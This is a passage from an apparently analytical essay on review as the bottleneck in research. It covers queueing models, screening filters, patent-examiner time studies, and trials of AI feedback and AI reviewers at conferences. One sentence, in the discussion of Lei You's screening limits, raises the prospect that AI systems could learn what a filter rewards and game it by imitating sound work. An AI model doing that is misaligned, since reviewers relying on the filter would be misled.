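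Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims already labelled as supported or not. The results closely match the formula, as expected, because the simulated reviewer picks claims at random and never misjudges one. The experiment does not show how people review. An experienced mathematician would probably do better than random checks by going straight to the lemma the proof depends on, while a tired one who misjudges some claims would do worse.

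### Who bears the cost of an error

Shallower review can be a sensible response to scarce time. In the example with 20-hour repairs, a reviewer who spends 2 hours on every result is already too thorough, and spending 1.25 hours would leave more time for everything else. Bartolucci and Vivo stress that their reviewers skip drafts because careful checking delays everyone else, not because they are lazy or biased. People may adjust too little, however. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested this kind of trade-off in a laboratory and found that participants stopped checking too early when queues were short and too late when they were long.

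But the checking rule works well only if the reviewer uses the right K. If reviewers bear a tenth of the cost of an escaped error and ignore the rest, the threshold is ten times as high at the same congestion cost. For the ordinary drafts in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, it would rise from 10.6% to 106%, so none of them would be worth checking. A reviewer could follow the rule perfectly and still do great harm to people who rely on the results. Delays also tend to have more visible victims than errors. A colleague whose paper is late complains this week, while an error may surface next year in another laboratory, where nobody knows who reviewed the original.

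Reviewers who have to repair the errors themselves have a reason to keep checking even when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo hold K fixed as congestion grows, so their threshold has no upper limit. But if the same people do the rework, a long queue makes their repair hours as costly as their review hours. Adding the congestion cost of rework to the rule gives a threshold that always stays below

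1 / (κ × hours of rework per escaped error)

With a catch rate of 2 per hour and 20-hour repairs, this limit is 1 / 40, or 2.5%. Such a team should never pass a draft unread if it has more than a 2.5% chance of containing an error, no matter how long the queue is. The limit disappears if another team does the repairs. The reviewer who spends half an hour on each of 80 results then has a full but manageable 40-hour week, while other people spend 177 hours repairing the errors.

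The same question affects how many reviewers an institution hires. *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers* (Wang, Debo and colleagues, 2010) models a manager who chooses staffing levels and the accuracy of the advice patients receive. In this model, an error's cost to the manager and its cost to the patient can affect the best staffing level in different ways. Making one kind of error more costly relative to the other also does not necessarily widen the gap between the two error rates. A journal that punishes referees more heavily for accepting bad papers may therefore not get the change in errors it expects, because referees can change how long they read as well as how they decide.

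## What the models say raises throughput

If a group judges its reviewers by how many results they pass, the reviewer who skims looks best. A better measure is the number of sound results that pass review each week. When reviewers never misjudge a candidate, it equals

sound results per week = (reviewer hours / hours per review) × share of reviewed candidates that are sound

Nobody knows for certain which results are sound, but a group can estimate how many are by taking a random tenth of the results it has passed and reviewing them again more thoroughly.

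### One change at a time

Suppose two reviewers have 80 hours a week between them and each review takes 2 hours. A quarter of the candidates are sound, and more arrive than the reviewers can review. They review 40 a week and pass 10 sound ones. The table compares ways to raise the number of sound candidates passed each week.

| Change | Reviews per week | Share of reviewed candidates that are sound | Sound results per week |
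|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Ten times as many candidates | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Reviews take 1.5 hours and are just as accurate | 53.3 | 25% | 13.3 |
| Better generation, so that 35% of candidates are sound | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| A third reviewer | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| A cheap filter that removes 60% of unsound candidates and 5% of sound ones | 40 | 44% | 17.7 |
| The filter, a third reviewer and 1.5-hour reviews together | 80 | 44% | 35.3 |

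Generating ten times as many candidates only lengthens the queue. A slower generator that makes fewer mistakes helps more, as long as it still produces 40 candidates a week. The gains from the filter, the extra reviewer and the shorter reviews multiply, because each changes a different part of the formula.

The filter does best here because it uses candidates that would otherwise go unread. Keeping both reviewers busy with the filter in place takes about 74 candidates a week. If only 40 arrived, the reviewers could check them all without a filter, and using one would cut output from 10 sound results a week to 9.5. The reviewers could also do the filtering themselves. If they spent 5 minutes screening each candidate and spotted bad ones as well as software does, they would pass 16.4 sound results a week. Screening would stop raising output at about 50 minutes per candidate.

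The order of the rows depends on what fraction of candidates are sound. If three quarters are sound, the filter raises output only from 30 to 35, while shorter reviews raise it to 40 and a third reviewer raises it to 45. If one in twenty is sound, the filter more than doubles output, from 2 to 4.4.

The row for shorter reviews applies only if they are just as accurate as longer ones. If reviewers cut reviews to 1.5 hours by reading less, output rises only from 8.8 to 8.9 sound results a week, given the earlier example's catch rate of 2 per hour and 20-hour repairs.

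### The five steps applied to review

In the starting example, 8 reviewer hours yield one sound result. Dividing the hours reviewers spend on other work by 8 therefore gives the number of sound results lost, which helps in applying Goldratt's five steps.

A group can look for the constraint by asking whether another hour of review would produce another checked result that week. Watson and colleagues describe a related check called buffer management, in which managers regularly compare the amount of work waiting at the constraint with the amount they planned. If reviewers working at a normal pace keep running out of work, the constraint is probably elsewhere.

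Exploiting the constraint means protecting the reviewers' time. If each of the two reviewers spends 4 hours a week on formatting, scheduling and asking authors for missing files, the group loses one sound result a week. If one in five submissions lacks its code or data, and a reviewer needs half an hour to notice, output falls from 10 sound results a week to 9.4. A script that rejects incomplete submissions on arrival restores output to 10.

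People who generate results subordinate their work to review by making the results quicker to check. An author can supply code that reruns the analysis, a list of assumptions, or a small case to work through by hand. This can conflict with how organisations reward people. Watson and colleagues report that Goldratt's early scheduling software left some workstations idle on purpose. Workers whose managers judged them on individual efficiency sometimes ignored the schedule and stayed busy by making parts for stock. A laboratory that rewards people for the number of drafts they produce can expect similar behaviour.

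Reducing rework also protects the constraint. Each 20-hour repair means the group produces 2.5 fewer sound results. Repeat reviews are easier to shorten, because they can concentrate on what changed if the first reviewer lists every flaw instead of stopping at the worst. A full list also spares the author several rounds of revision. If 12 of the 40 weekly reviews are repeats and each takes half an hour instead of 2 hours, the group saves 18 hours a week.

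Elevating the constraint, by adding or training reviewers, can be well worth the time it takes. Suppose training a third reviewer takes 100 hours of the other two reviewers' time. The group loses 12.5 sound results, then gains 5 a week, so it recovers the loss in two and a half weeks. Fees and submission quotas instead change what arrives for review, by making authors screen their own work.

The fifth step is to look for the next bottleneck, and remedies for the old one can now reduce throughput. With a third reviewer and 1.5-hour reviews, the group can check 80 candidates a week. If it generates only 80, generation is now the bottleneck. The filter then reduces the number of sound results the reviewers find from 20 a week to 19, and leaves more than a third of their time free.

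### How far a filter can go

The filter in the table sorts candidates into two piles, and 44% of those in the better pile are sound. Once that pile is large enough to fill the reviewers' week, adding candidates does not raise output, which is 17.7 whether the filter sorts 74 candidates a week or 4,000.

A filter that scores each candidate can make better use of a large pool, because reviewers can check the highest-scoring candidates first. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and sound candidates score one standard deviation higher on average than unsound ones. If the two reviewers check the top 40 candidates, they find 15.6 sound results a week in a pool of 80, 25.5 in a pool of 400 and 33.2 in a pool of 4,000. Increasing the pool from 4,000 to 40,000 adds only 3.3 more.

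Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives general limits on this combination of cheap screening and scarce checking. In the model, someone screens K candidates and fully checks B of them. A share p of the candidates is "informative", which means that a full check reveals something about the question being studied. Here we can take these to be the sound candidates. The last quantity, J, measures in bits how much the screening signal reveals about which candidates are informative. A filter that guesses has a J of 0. When a quarter of candidates are sound, a perfect filter has a J of 0.81, and the filter in the table has about 0.20. However cleverly someone uses the screening signal,

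share of checked candidates that are sound ≤ p + √(0.35 × J × K / B)

where 0.35 is half the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. For the filter in the table, with K at 74 and B at 40, the limit is 61%, compared with the 44% it achieves.

Multiplying both sides by B gives a limit on the number of sound results. The limit is the sum of B × p, for checking at random, and √(0.35 × J × K × B), for the benefit of screening. Screening four times as many candidates, or using a filter that provides four times as much information, can at most double the benefit of screening. The paper measures output in bits of uncertainty removed, which multiplies the whole expression by the information gained from one useful check. It calls the largest possible reduction in uncertainty per period "epistemic throughput".

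You's paper proves that checking the highest-scoring candidates gives a gain that grows in the same square-root form as the limit, provided that the screening signal is weak and K / B stays fixed. When reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of the pool, the gain depends on how far the best candidates stand out. The next table uses the paper's definitions and gives the checked candidates' average score in standard deviations above the mean. The heavy-tailed scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, which produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does.

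| Candidates screened per full check | Bell-curve scores | Heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 13.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 25.5 |

When scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 candidates score only a little higher than the best of 1,000, so the general limit can be far too high. Suppose 4,000 candidates arrive each week, one in 100 is sound, and the screening signal carries 0.001 bits. Reviewers who check 40 at random find 0.4 sound candidates a week. The limit allows 7.8, but reviewers using a bell-curve score that carries the same 0.001 bits find about 1.

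You suggests testing whether doubling the pool noticeably improves the few best candidates. If it does not, more screening is unlikely to help. The paper also recommends designing screening so that it occasionally turns up candidates that are easy to check and highly informative, such as one that comes with a machine-checked proof.

The proofs assume that candidates are independent, that every full check takes the same effort and reveals for certain whether a candidate was worth checking, and that nobody tries to fool the filter. The last assumption matters most for large pools. If authors or AI systems learn what the filter rewards, the highest scores may go to the candidates that best imitate sound work. More screening could then make the checked set worse, which cannot happen in the model. Trials are needed to find out whether real filters achieve error rates like those in the example.

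### When the unusual results are the ones that matter

A filter that loses 5% of sound results probably does not lose them evenly. Suppose one sound result in ten is unusual, for example because it uses a method from another field, and all the losses fall on this group. The filter then rejects half of the unusual sound results. Reviewers find 0.93 of these a week, down from 1 before they had the filter, while the total number of sound results they find rises from 10 to 17.7 a week. A manager who sees only the total would not notice the decline.

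The loss is so small because the filter also lets the group draw on a larger pool. The filter passes about 54% of all candidates. Reviewers find more of a given kind of sound result than they would without the filter if it passes that kind at a higher rate than 54%, and fewer if the rate is lower. A filter that rejected 30% of unusual sound results would still increase the number of them that reviewers find, while one that rejected 80% would cut that number by more than half.

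A group can find out which case it is in by reviewing some rejected candidates, but this is slow because only 2.7% of them are sound. If the reviewers spend a tenth of their time on the rejected pile, they find one sound result about every nine weeks and give up almost two sound results a week from the better pile. It may be quicker to run the filter on older results that seemed strange at the time and turned out to be right. The filter must not have been trained on those results, or the test will make it look better than it is. Neither check helps much with a kind of result nobody has seen before, so this objection has only a partial answer.

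### Making results quicker to check

Reviewers can also read less without missing more if the material is better organised. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that scientists should design for the effort that verification takes. The argument concerns validity, or whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. Reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure, but they must follow long chains of reasoning to check its validity.

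Ma attributes much of this work to prose. An author has in mind a network of claims, the evidence for each, and the assumptions they share. Writing the paper turns that network into a single line of text and leaves parts of it out. A limitation may appear in one paragraph without a link to the claims it weakens. Every reviewer then has to rebuild the network, repeating work that the author could have done once.

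The proposed remedy is a "blueprint", a file that accompanies the paper and records its argument as a graph. The nodes include claims, evidence and assumptions, and the links show which nodes support or contradict each other. A reviewer can examine one claim and its support without reading the rest, and several reviewers can work on different parts. Reviewers who doubt a claim attach a "risk" node to it, which the author must answer or accommodate. Software also flags warning signs, such as a claim marked as supported that has no support in the graph.

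Ma adapted the idea from a tool for mathematicians who use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The tool divides a long proof into small statements and shows which ones Lean has verified. In most other research, a computer can't settle whether evidence supports a claim, so a blueprint only makes human inspection easier.

Whether this raises throughput depends on whose time is scarce. Suppose a blueprint takes the author 3 hours and saves each reviewer half an hour. With one reviewer per result, the group spends 2.5 more hours on each result, but output still rises from 10 sound results a week to 13.3 if authors have time to spare and reviewers do not. If the same people write and review, and all of them are busy, the blueprint raises output only when more than six people check the result. That will often be true of widely used results but not of most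 others.

Ma expects AI agents to do much of the structuring, which would reduce the 3 hours. But Ma concedes that an AI system can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, and claims only that a false blueprint is specific enough for a reviewer to test whether one piece of evidence supports one claim. An author can also hide the hardest part of an argument in a single large node, and software cannot check whether the argument is divided well. Interpretive and ethnographic research may not fit the format at all. Some claims can be checked only by repeating the experiment, and a better description of the argument saves little of that work.

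Nobody has yet shown that blueprints save reviewers time. Ma has built a prototype but calls the benefit a hypothesis, and would test it by measuring how long blueprints take to write and whether reviewers who use them find more errors than reviewers who read prose. Journals could also end up demanding blueprints from authors without making review any faster.

### Results of unequal value

Ten corrected typing errors and ten new theorems both count as ten sound results. A group that maximises the count will therefore review whatever is quick and likely to pass. The theory of constraints has an answer to this for factories. According to Watson and colleagues, Robert Fox introduced a measure in 1987 called contribution per constraint minute, which is the money a product brings in for each minute it occupies the bottleneck. Retailers have used the same idea to decide which goods deserve limited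 shelf space. For research, the equivalent is

expected value per reviewer hour = value if sound × chance of being sound / hours of review

The values in the next table are in multiples of the value of one bug fix.

| Candidate | Value if sound | Chance of being sound | Review time | Sound results per reviewer hour | Expected value per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 1 | 80% | 0.5 hours | 1.6 | 1.6 |
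| Experiment | 10 | 25% | 2 hours | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Proof of an open problem | 1,000 | 10% | 40 hours | 0.0025 | 2.5 |

Reviewing the proof is the best use of a reviewer's time when results are measured by value, although it is the worst when they are only counted. A filter should therefore account for value too, because one that keeps only candidates with at least a 20% chance of being sound would discard the proof.

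The weakness is that someone has to guess the values. If the proof were worth 500 bug fixes instead of 1,000, it would drop from first place to a tie for last. People often discover the value of a result years later, and even a failed result may teach them something. Reserving some review time for a rough category, such as long and ambitious work, requires less precise guesses and still stops quick items from taking every hour.

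Ranking by the bottleneck's time can also go wrong when more than one stage is nearly full, because a result that needs little review may need a lot of laboratory time. Watson and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that the theory's techniques give workable answers but not always the best ones. They list product mix among the problems that still need research.

### The theory of constraints as a management method

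The published results of the theory of constraints are favourable enough to raise some doubt. Mabin and Balderstone analysed more than 80 successful applications, most of them in manufacturing, and found no reports of failure despite extensive searches (*The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*, 2003). Watson and colleagues summarise figures from an earlier review by the same two researchers.

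| Measure | Average change | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to delivery | −70% | 32 |
| Manufacturing time | −65% | 14 |
| Stock | −49% | 32 |
| Throughput or revenue | +63% | 22 |
| Meeting of due dates | +44% | 13 |

The average for throughput leaves out an increase of 600% at Lucent Technologies.

These averages describe companies that succeeded and published their figures, so a manager can't use them to judge how likely the method is to work. If several hundred plants had tried it and most had given up without publishing anything, the literature could look much the same. Watson and colleagues do report a failed implementation at M&M Mars, which sued the company that sold Goldratt's original software. M&M Mars argued that the seller should have known the software was unsuitable for its plant, and the two sides settled.

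Health care shows the same pattern. *Outcomes of managing healthcare services using the Theory of Constraints* (Bacelar-Silva, Cox and Rodrigues, 2022) reviewed 42 implementations, all of which reported positive outcomes. Some of its material came from conferences of the organisation that certifies the theory's practitioners, where people have little reason to present a failure. *Theory of constraints in healthcare*, a review of 36 articles published between 1999 and mid-2021, also found positive outcomes in almost every implementation.

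Comparisons with other methods are more informative, but their results conflict. *Survey-based comparison of performance and change in performance of firms* (2010) surveyed companies on their performance over three years. Those that had adopted the theory of constraints reported the best performance and the largest improvement. Those that combined it with just-in-time production, which keeps stock low by making parts only when the next stage needs them, reported a decline. Both findings are self-reported, and well-run companies may be more likely to adopt a new method.

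Studies that directly compare the theory of constraints with just-in-time production also conflict. In some, the theory did better. In one it gave less output with more stock, and in another the better method depended on how much stock the line held. Watson and colleagues, who list these studies, blame vague definitions, because researchers who applied the theory differently were in effect testing different methods.

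A medical practice may be the closest case to a shortage of reviewers, because a specialist's time can limit how many patients are treated. Bacelar-Silva, Cox and Rodrigues (2024), in *Achieving rapid and significant results in healthcare services*, describe a doctor who applied the five steps and drum-buffer-rope to an eye-imaging practice. Within a few weeks, the practice treated 64% more patients at little or no expense. This is a single case, but it suggests that organizing the work better can free a lot of an expert's time. A research group could check whether this is true of its own reviewers by recording what they do for a week before it hires another one.

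## Experiments on reviewers with less time or with AI help

A week of time records shows where reviewers' hours go, but not how many more errors they would miss with less time. The earlier examples of shallow review assumed a catch rate. Measuring one requires giving the same reviewers less time for similar work and seeing how many errors they miss. The US Patent Office unintentionally sets up this comparison, because it allots examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them.

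### Patent examiners with half the time

An examiner decides whether an invention is useful, new and not obvious, mainly by comparing it with earlier patents and publications. Examiners get an average of 19 hours per application to read it, search for earlier work, write the decision, reply to the applicant's arguments and often hold an interview with the applicant's lawyer. Each promotion cuts this time by 10% to 15%, so an examiner at grade 14 of the government pay scale gets roughly half as long per application as one at grade 7.

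Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. They used more than a million applications that the office dealt with between 2002 and 2012, and staff records obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so the study has to isolate the effect of time. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at a lower grade, which removes differences between strict and lenient examiners. Examiners reach a given grade after different numbers of years, so the effect of grade can be separated from that of experience. Some pay rises leave the hours unchanged and serve as a comparison. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners do not tend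 to get better inventions.

As examiners' time per application fell, they searched less, granted more patents, and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that when time per application fell by about half, grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 15% to 28%. These figures imply that the grant rate rose from about 67% to between 77% and 86%.

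The extra patents seem to have been of below-average quality, rather than good ones of a kind that the same examiners had wrongly refused when they were junior. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by checking whether inventors with an American patent also obtained one from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar requirements but spend more on each application. After promotions that cut examiners' time, fewer of these inventors did. This evidence is indirect, since foreign offices make mistakes too.

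An examiner with half the time per application handles 200 applications in the hours that once covered 100, so an office that counted only finished applications would record a doubling of output. The number of patents granted rises from 67 to between 154 and 172. If every extra grant is a mistake, 20 to 38 of these patents, or 13% to 22%, are ones the same examiner would have refused with more time.

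The estimates put the fall in refusals at 30% to 58%, from about 33 per 100 applications to between 14 and 23. On the exponential catch curve in the earlier examples, halving the time can never lose more than half of the catches, because the first half of a review finds at least as much as the second. The upper estimate exceeds that limit, possibly because examiners have to read an application before they can find anything wrong with it. If 6 of 20 hours go to reading, a cut to 10 hours leaves 4 hours for the search instead of 14. Reviewers of long proofs or unfamiliar code also need time to read before they can find errors, so the exponential curve may understate the harm from very short reviews.

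In 2019 the researchers presented later figures to congressional staff. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that they drew on 1.4 million applications and found a grant rate 29% higher for examiners at grade 14 than for those at grade 7. They also argued that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. The 19-point figure is a projection, because the data come from an office that gives examiners less time as they advance.

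### What the patent results say about research

Hurried examiners err towards granting partly because of the law. The office has to presume that an application is valid, and an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal must grant the patent. A grant also needs almost no written justification. Hurried reviewers will probably also err towards acceptance in a software team that merges every change nobody objects to. A journal that publishes only papers for which a referee makes a strong case may instead reject good papers when its referees are short of time. The patent results support the claim that less time means more wrong decisions, but whether those errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections depends on the default decision when a reviewer finds nothing to say.

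The size of the effect is harder to transfer to refereeing. Examiners are full-time employees with quotas, whereas referees are usually volunteers who can decline a paper or let it wait. The study's hours are also those allotted to examiners, some of whom may have worked longer to do a proper job. If so, actually halving their time would have a larger effect than estimated.

Frakes and Wasserman found that experienced patent examiners have the fewest hours per application and grant the most patents, which undermines the common proposal to improve patent quality by retaining them. A research group that sends its best reviewer twice as many results as everyone else risks the same outcome.

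### Hospital staff under sustained load

Unlike patent examiners, who get a fixed amount of time, many workers set their own pace. KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied how workload affects that pace in two hospital services, patient transport and heart and chest surgery. Staff in both worked faster when the load rose, with porters taking less time per trip and surgical patients going home sooner. The pace fell again when high load persisted, and long periods of overwork were associated with higher mortality among the surgical patients.

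Most of the queueing formulas keep capacity constant, so they leave out this decline. Suppose a group of reviewers normally finishes 40 results a week, manages 44 in a busy week, and drops to 36 after two months of busy weeks. If a manager saw the first busy week and began sending them 44 results every week, the backlog would eventually grow by 8 a week. The manager might also conclude from the first weeks that the reviewers had been slack before.

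The comparison with research has limits here too. A hospital sometimes has to free a bed the same day, but a proof can usually wait, so reviewers may let a long queue grow. Hospital staff can also learn from sending a patient home too early, because the consequences tend to appear within days or weeks, whereas reviewers may never hear about an error they missed.

### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

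If reviewers cannot safely go faster on their own, AI might help them. To show that an AI tool raises throughput, researchers would have to give it to only some reviewers, record how long each review takes, and count the errors each reviewer catches. Reviewers' satisfaction with the tool is a poor substitute for these measurements, since people can like a tool that slows them down.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, ran a randomised trial of large language model (LLM) feedback for reviewers, covering more than 44,000 reviews of its 2025 submissions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which read each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It commented on vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks.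 The developers did not design it to suggest new criticisms. Only reviewers and the program chairs could see the comments. Reviewers could ignore them, and they played no part in acceptance decisions.

The organisers divided the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were due to get AI feedback. 18,946 reviews received it, at about 50 cents each. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Thakkar and colleagues chose 100 revised reviews from those whose authors had adopted most of the suggestions. Two researchers in AI compared these with the original versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision in 89 cases. Reviewers as a whole adopted only 12,222 of 69,836 suggestions, according to a count made by AI.

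Authors' replies to reviewers were also 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that AI feedback makes some reviews more specific, which authors probably appreciate. Thakkar and colleagues did not record reviewers' hours or count errors in the papers. The feedback probably increased the hours, because reviewers read it after finishing their reviews. If reading it took 5 minutes per review, reading alone added almost 1,600 hours. The system also rarely pointed out that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper, although this kind of help is the most likely to prevent wrong decisions. The developers allowed it only when the misunderstanding was certain and the system could quote the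 relevant passage.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference. The reviewers found the feedback relevant but questioned its substance. They welcomed help with clarity and resisted comments that challenged their judgement. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study that did look at time, in which reviewers who used ChatGPT found it easier to put their judgements into words but did not finish sooner overall, because they had to verify what it wrote.

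### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further in late 2025, giving each of 22,977 papers a complete, clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. It went through each paper in five stages, one of which checked correctness and could run code to test the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews contained no scores, and they did not replace any human reviewers.

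In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them above human reviews at identifying technical errors, but also as more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor issues. Committee members, who include the reviewers, answered some further questions:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
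| It overlooked points that a human would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

These results are all respondents' opinions. The survey drew about 2,000 responses on the AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven papers, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Everyone also knew which review came from AI. The last row matters most for escaped errors, because a correct warning prevents an error only if someone acts on it. Many reviewers may have already found the main problems themselves, leaving little for the AI review to change. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and gave them extra work, so the pilot may have increased the hours spent on each paper.

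Biswas and colleagues did count errors in a separate test, using AI to insert 783 faults into papers that the conference had accepted a year earlier and then running the review system on them. The system found 63.9% of the faults, while a single prompt to the same kind of model found 42.9%. It found 76.4% of the faults in correctness and did worst on faults in how a paper presented its significance, finding 44.8%. One of the system's five stages had found more of these, but some were left out of the final review.

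A detection rate of 63.9% would be valuable if it held for natural errors. The reviewer who spends half an hour on each of 80 results a week, with a catch rate of 2 per hour, lets 8.8 errors escape. If the AI system caught 63.9% of those, 3.2 would remain. The reviewer would need about another half hour per result, or 40 more hours a week, to do as well alone.

This calculation assumes that AI is as good at finding the errors people miss as it is at finding others, that the reviewer acts on every correct warning, and that reading the warnings takes no time. Errors that are subtle for people may well be subtle for AI too. Inserted faults may also be easier to find than errors that came from an author's own misunderstanding, because the rest of the paper was written without the faults. The test has no human reviewers for comparison, and it counts the faults found but not the false alarms.

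### Are the criticisms correct?

False alarms use up reviewer time because someone has to read and reject each one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how common they are. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals that had published their referees' reports, and had three AI models review the original manuscripts. They split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching fields judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and had enough evidence.

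| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best referee but gave less space to trivial ones. Comparing percentages favours AI somewhat, because Kim and colleagues told the models to give at most five criticisms, while human referees averaged almost nine and included whatever they noticed. The best referees did much better in absolute numbers, with the scientists giving full marks 544 times to criticisms from top-rated humans and 259 times to those from GPT-5.2.

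About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms, and 48.1% met all three standards. AI found real problems that several expert referees had missed. This is closer to a count of errors caught than anything in the two conference studies, but many of the criticisms concern missing explanations or extra analyses. The scientists' judgements are also uncertain. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60% of the time.

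A second AI reviewer adds less than a second human does. Kim and colleagues found that two AI models made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of the pairs they compared, compared with about 3% for two humans. One model alone raised 27% of the human referees' criticisms, and all three models together raised 46%. If each model had independently found a random 27%, the three would have reached 61%. A conference that replaced three referees with three models would lose more than half of the referees' criticisms. Using one model alongside the referees would reduce the variety of views very little.

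The study by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check a criticism, though it did not test whether AI saves referees time. The scientists spent 469 hours on about 3,900 ratings, or about 7 minutes each, including the time to read the papers. At that rate, an AI review with four criticisms takes about half an hour to check, which is as much time as the AI review saved in the example of 80 results a week. Checking would take less time for referees who have to read the paper anyway, and more for points about an unfamiliar method. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study, and they may make fewer mistakes.

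### Filtering proofs before experts read them

Giving referees criticisms of a paper they have to read anyway can improve the review but rarely shortens the queue. A filter can shorten it, but the earlier example only assumed the filter's rates (60% of unsound candidates removed and 5% of sound ones). *OSVerify*, a system for checking mathematical solutions, now provides measured rates.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the observation that it is easier to judge whether a particular error is real than to find one. Their method, OSVerify, splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and asks an AI model to list possible errors in each part and in the whole. For each listed error, it then asks a model 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the largest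 share of "serious" votes that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects solutions whose score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of sound solutions rejected but lets more unsound ones through.

Nie and colleagues tested the method on three sets of solutions already known to be right or wrong. They used fairly weak models to imitate research problems too hard for the model doing the checking. The usual alternative is to ask a model several times whether the whole solution is right and count the votes. The table shows the share of unsound solutions that each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones.

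| Method | Putnam, a university competition | Hard2Verify, competition-level problems | First Proof, research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the whole solution | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training for the error check | 90% | 83% | 62% |

On research problems, OSVerify comes close to the assumed filter. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of solutions an expert has to review for each sound one found:

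reviews per sound solution = 1 + (unsound candidates / sound candidates) × (share of unsound that pass / share of sound that pass)

If a quarter of candidates are sound, there are three unsound ones for each sound one. Finding a sound candidate then takes 1 + 3 × 0.42 / 0.95 = 2.3 reviews with the 58% filter, compared with 4 without it. Two reviewers who check 40 candidates a week would find 17 sound ones instead of 10. If only one candidate in twenty is sound, the filter reduces the number of reviews per sound candidate from 20 to 9.4.

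These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they measured the result on. A user would have to set the threshold in advance. For the Putnam problems, the researchers tested this by using 100 other sound solutions to set a threshold for OSVerify without the extra training. It then rejected 45 of 58 unsound solutions (78%) and 2 of 50 sound ones. Simple voting, with a threshold set the same way, rejected no solutions.

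Two rejections out of 50 is a rate of 4%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The research set contains only 35 sound solutions, so a 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection. In the Putnam set, all the sound solutions are official ones and all the unsound ones come from AI models, so a filter might partly learn to recognise who wrote a solution. Authorship does not match soundness as closely in the other two sets, and there the extra training made little difference.

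OSVerify's results count the errors caught and include a false-rejection rate, so they are more useful for predicting throughput than the conference surveys, but they leave out reviewer hours. Nie and colleagues equate fewer unsound solutions to review with less work, but the ones that pass probably have the best-hidden errors. Suppose an expert takes 20 minutes to dismiss an obvious failure and 5 hours to dismiss a subtle one. A filter that removes 58 obvious failures out of 100 unsound solutions saves about 19 hours. If the remaining 42 are all subtle, they still take 210 hours, so the filter saves only about 8% of the time spent on unsound solutions.

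Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to check 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. A filter that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have discarded 11 important results, so OSVerify has to judge whether an error is serious as well as whether it is real.

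## Records from software companies and AI laboratories

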